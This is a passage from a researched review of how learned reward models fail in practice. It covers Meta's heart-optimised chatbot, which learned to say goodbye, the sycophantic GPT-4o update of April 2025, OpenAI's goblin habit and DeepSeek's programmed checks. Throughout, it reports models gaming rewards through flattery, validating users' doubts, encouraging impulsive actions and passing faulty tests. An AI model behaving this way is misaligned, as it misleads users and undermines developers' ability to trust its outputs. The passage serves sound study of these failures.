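Stiennon and colleagues then trained a new reward model on data that included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained against the old one. They tested the new model's resistance to optimisation only with best-of-n, up to n = 2,048 (6.6 nats), so the published results don't show how it would perform under strong reinforcement learning. At the same average learned reward, labellers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further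 from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues later found a similar result in simulations.

People can like a policy that reflects milder reward errors. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher about two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time. The best policy also wrote longer summaries than the posts' authors did. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate against their summaries by about 5 points, to 65%.

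Dubois and colleagues' experiment with crowdworkers, described earlier, also found that human win rates rose and then fell. Both studies used paid raters who compared two responses at a time, and neither followed users over time.

### Live tests at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested three strengths of optimisation on users of Meta's AI chatbot. They fitted a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand replies. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on this prediction. The weights on learned rewards for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

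| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Learned helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The two policies trained on hearts therefore learned to end conversations. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the more strongly optimised one sometimes answered every message with a farewell, even when the user typed gibberish.

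These farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, their growth from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would increase hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues suspect that a more cheerful tone contributed. The gain for the middle version is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The calculation treats prompts as independent, even though the test assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to versions.

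Heart reactions never began to fall, unlike the ratings in the summarisation study. The reward model predicted hearts, and users did give more of them, so the main error was treating hearts as a measure of quality, which a more accurate reward model would not have fixed. Across ten earlier chatbot models, none of them trained for hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions, but this correlation did not predict the farewells. The drop in helpfulness is weaker evidence of harm because it was measured by another learned reward model, not by people.

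In a different Meta product, users' behaviour did get worse. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team trained reward models on annotators' comparisons and optimised the policy against them. After the public launch, they tested each new version against the current one for a week on randomly chosen users.

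The reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, whereas earlier successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, but engagement among those who did engage fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user prompts used to build the reward model's training data. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again.

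The 65% limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based on one failure. The other seven versions released after launch all raised engagement. One failure in eight is consistent with an underlying failure rate from 0.3% to 53%. These tests could also detect only failures that reduced engagement, so a version that kept people talking by flattering them would have counted as a success.

The reward model also overestimated how much successful versions had improved. Before launch, annotators preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's figures were 53.6% to 57.6%. A developer relying on the reward model alone would have judged even this routine progress to be several times as large as annotators did.

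Nie and colleagues use a model of annotators' preferences as their main reward. They found predictions of users' behaviour too noisy for that role, and ended up using only two of them, the chance that a user continues the conversation and the chance of a thumbs-up, to select examples for supervised training. For reinforcement learning, they favour prompts whose responses have low or widely varying scores. Favouring varied scores fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy learns slowly when its responses all score about the same.

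### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern of "overly flattering or agreeable" responses that exploit human evaluators' quirks rather than give better answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

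OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how memory was used and how fresh the data was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days before giving this assessment, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

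Reward changes that are harmless individually can easily do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering response 1.0 below a candid one, and two changes each raise the flattering response's score by 0.6. The flattering response still scores 0.4 lower with either change alone, but 0.2 higher with both. At a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy would choose the candid response about 55 times as often as the flattering one with either change alone, but the flattering one about seven times as often with both. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its reward weights, but they show why testing each change separately is not enough.

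OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small live test liked the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive test results. OpenAI has since said that behaviour or personality problems can block a release, even when live tests look good.

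This case is strong evidence that a bad combination of rewards can pass a large developer's checks and reach the public, but much weaker evidence about the role of a learned reward. OpenAI does not say that it trained a reward model on the thumbs ratings, though it presumably did, because reinforcement learning needs scores for new responses that no user has rated. It also does not report retraining the model with each change removed, which would have shown how much each one contributed.

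Even if the thumbs reward was the main cause, it may have predicted users' ratings accurately, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, a more accurate reward model would not have helped, as with the hearts, and neither would DPO trained on pairs that reflect the same ratings.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a smaller case that shows more clearly how a reward error spreads. It traces the growing tendency of the company's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

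The chatbot mentioned goblins mostly to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent per response as under other settings. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

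Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread to responses without the prompt, and that later using model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality option, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

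Most of the theory and experiments described so far involve one policy trained against one reward. In this case, an error could pass to a later model through the training data, so OpenAI had to filter the data as well as remove the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning creatures to its coding tool, Codex.

The evidence for the cause is better than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI could compare scores on the same tasks and track the habit with and without the prompt. But OpenAI did not report a training run without the reward, or say whether the reward came from a model fitted to preferences or from a language model given written instructions for judging. The habit was also unusually easy to find, since anyone can count the word "goblin". A slight tendency to overstate confidence could spread in the same way and be much harder to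 detect.

### Where DeepSeek uses learned rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, limits the risk by avoiding learned rewards in much of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics, coding and logic using only programmed checks, which compare a final answer with the correct one or run code against test cases. The researchers say they avoided neural reward models in these areas because policies tend to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described programmed checks as resistant to manipulation.

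For R1, the version meant for general use, Guo and colleagues added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. To reduce errors, they averaged four judgements of each pair with the order of the responses randomised, dropped pairs with similar scores, and kept the chosen and rejected responses comparable in length. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead R1 to exploit the reward models.

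The evidence given is a training run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The decline matters, but the helpfulness model was not meant to measure programming skill. The plot therefore shows that optimising one reward can damage another ability, but it doesn't directly show that the answers became less helpful.

With the short final stage, R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect the style of judging, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs for the helpfulness model in that benchmark's prompt format.

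Programmed checks also have flaws, but these differ from errors in a learned reward. For many coding problems, Guo and colleagues had a language model write test cases, then filtered them using correct and incorrect solutions. A program that passes every test but fails on some untested input still earns the full reward. Developers can fix this by adding the missing test, without collecting any preferences. Cases in which a model passes faulty tests without solving the task are therefore not evidence about learned reward models.

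Some tasks have a correct answer that can take many forms, so DeepSeek-V3's training used a reward model to decide whether a response matched the reference. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each verdict, which DeepSeek says helps reduce its exploitation. For tasks such as writing, which cannot be checked reliably, Guo and colleagues relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They consider scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.
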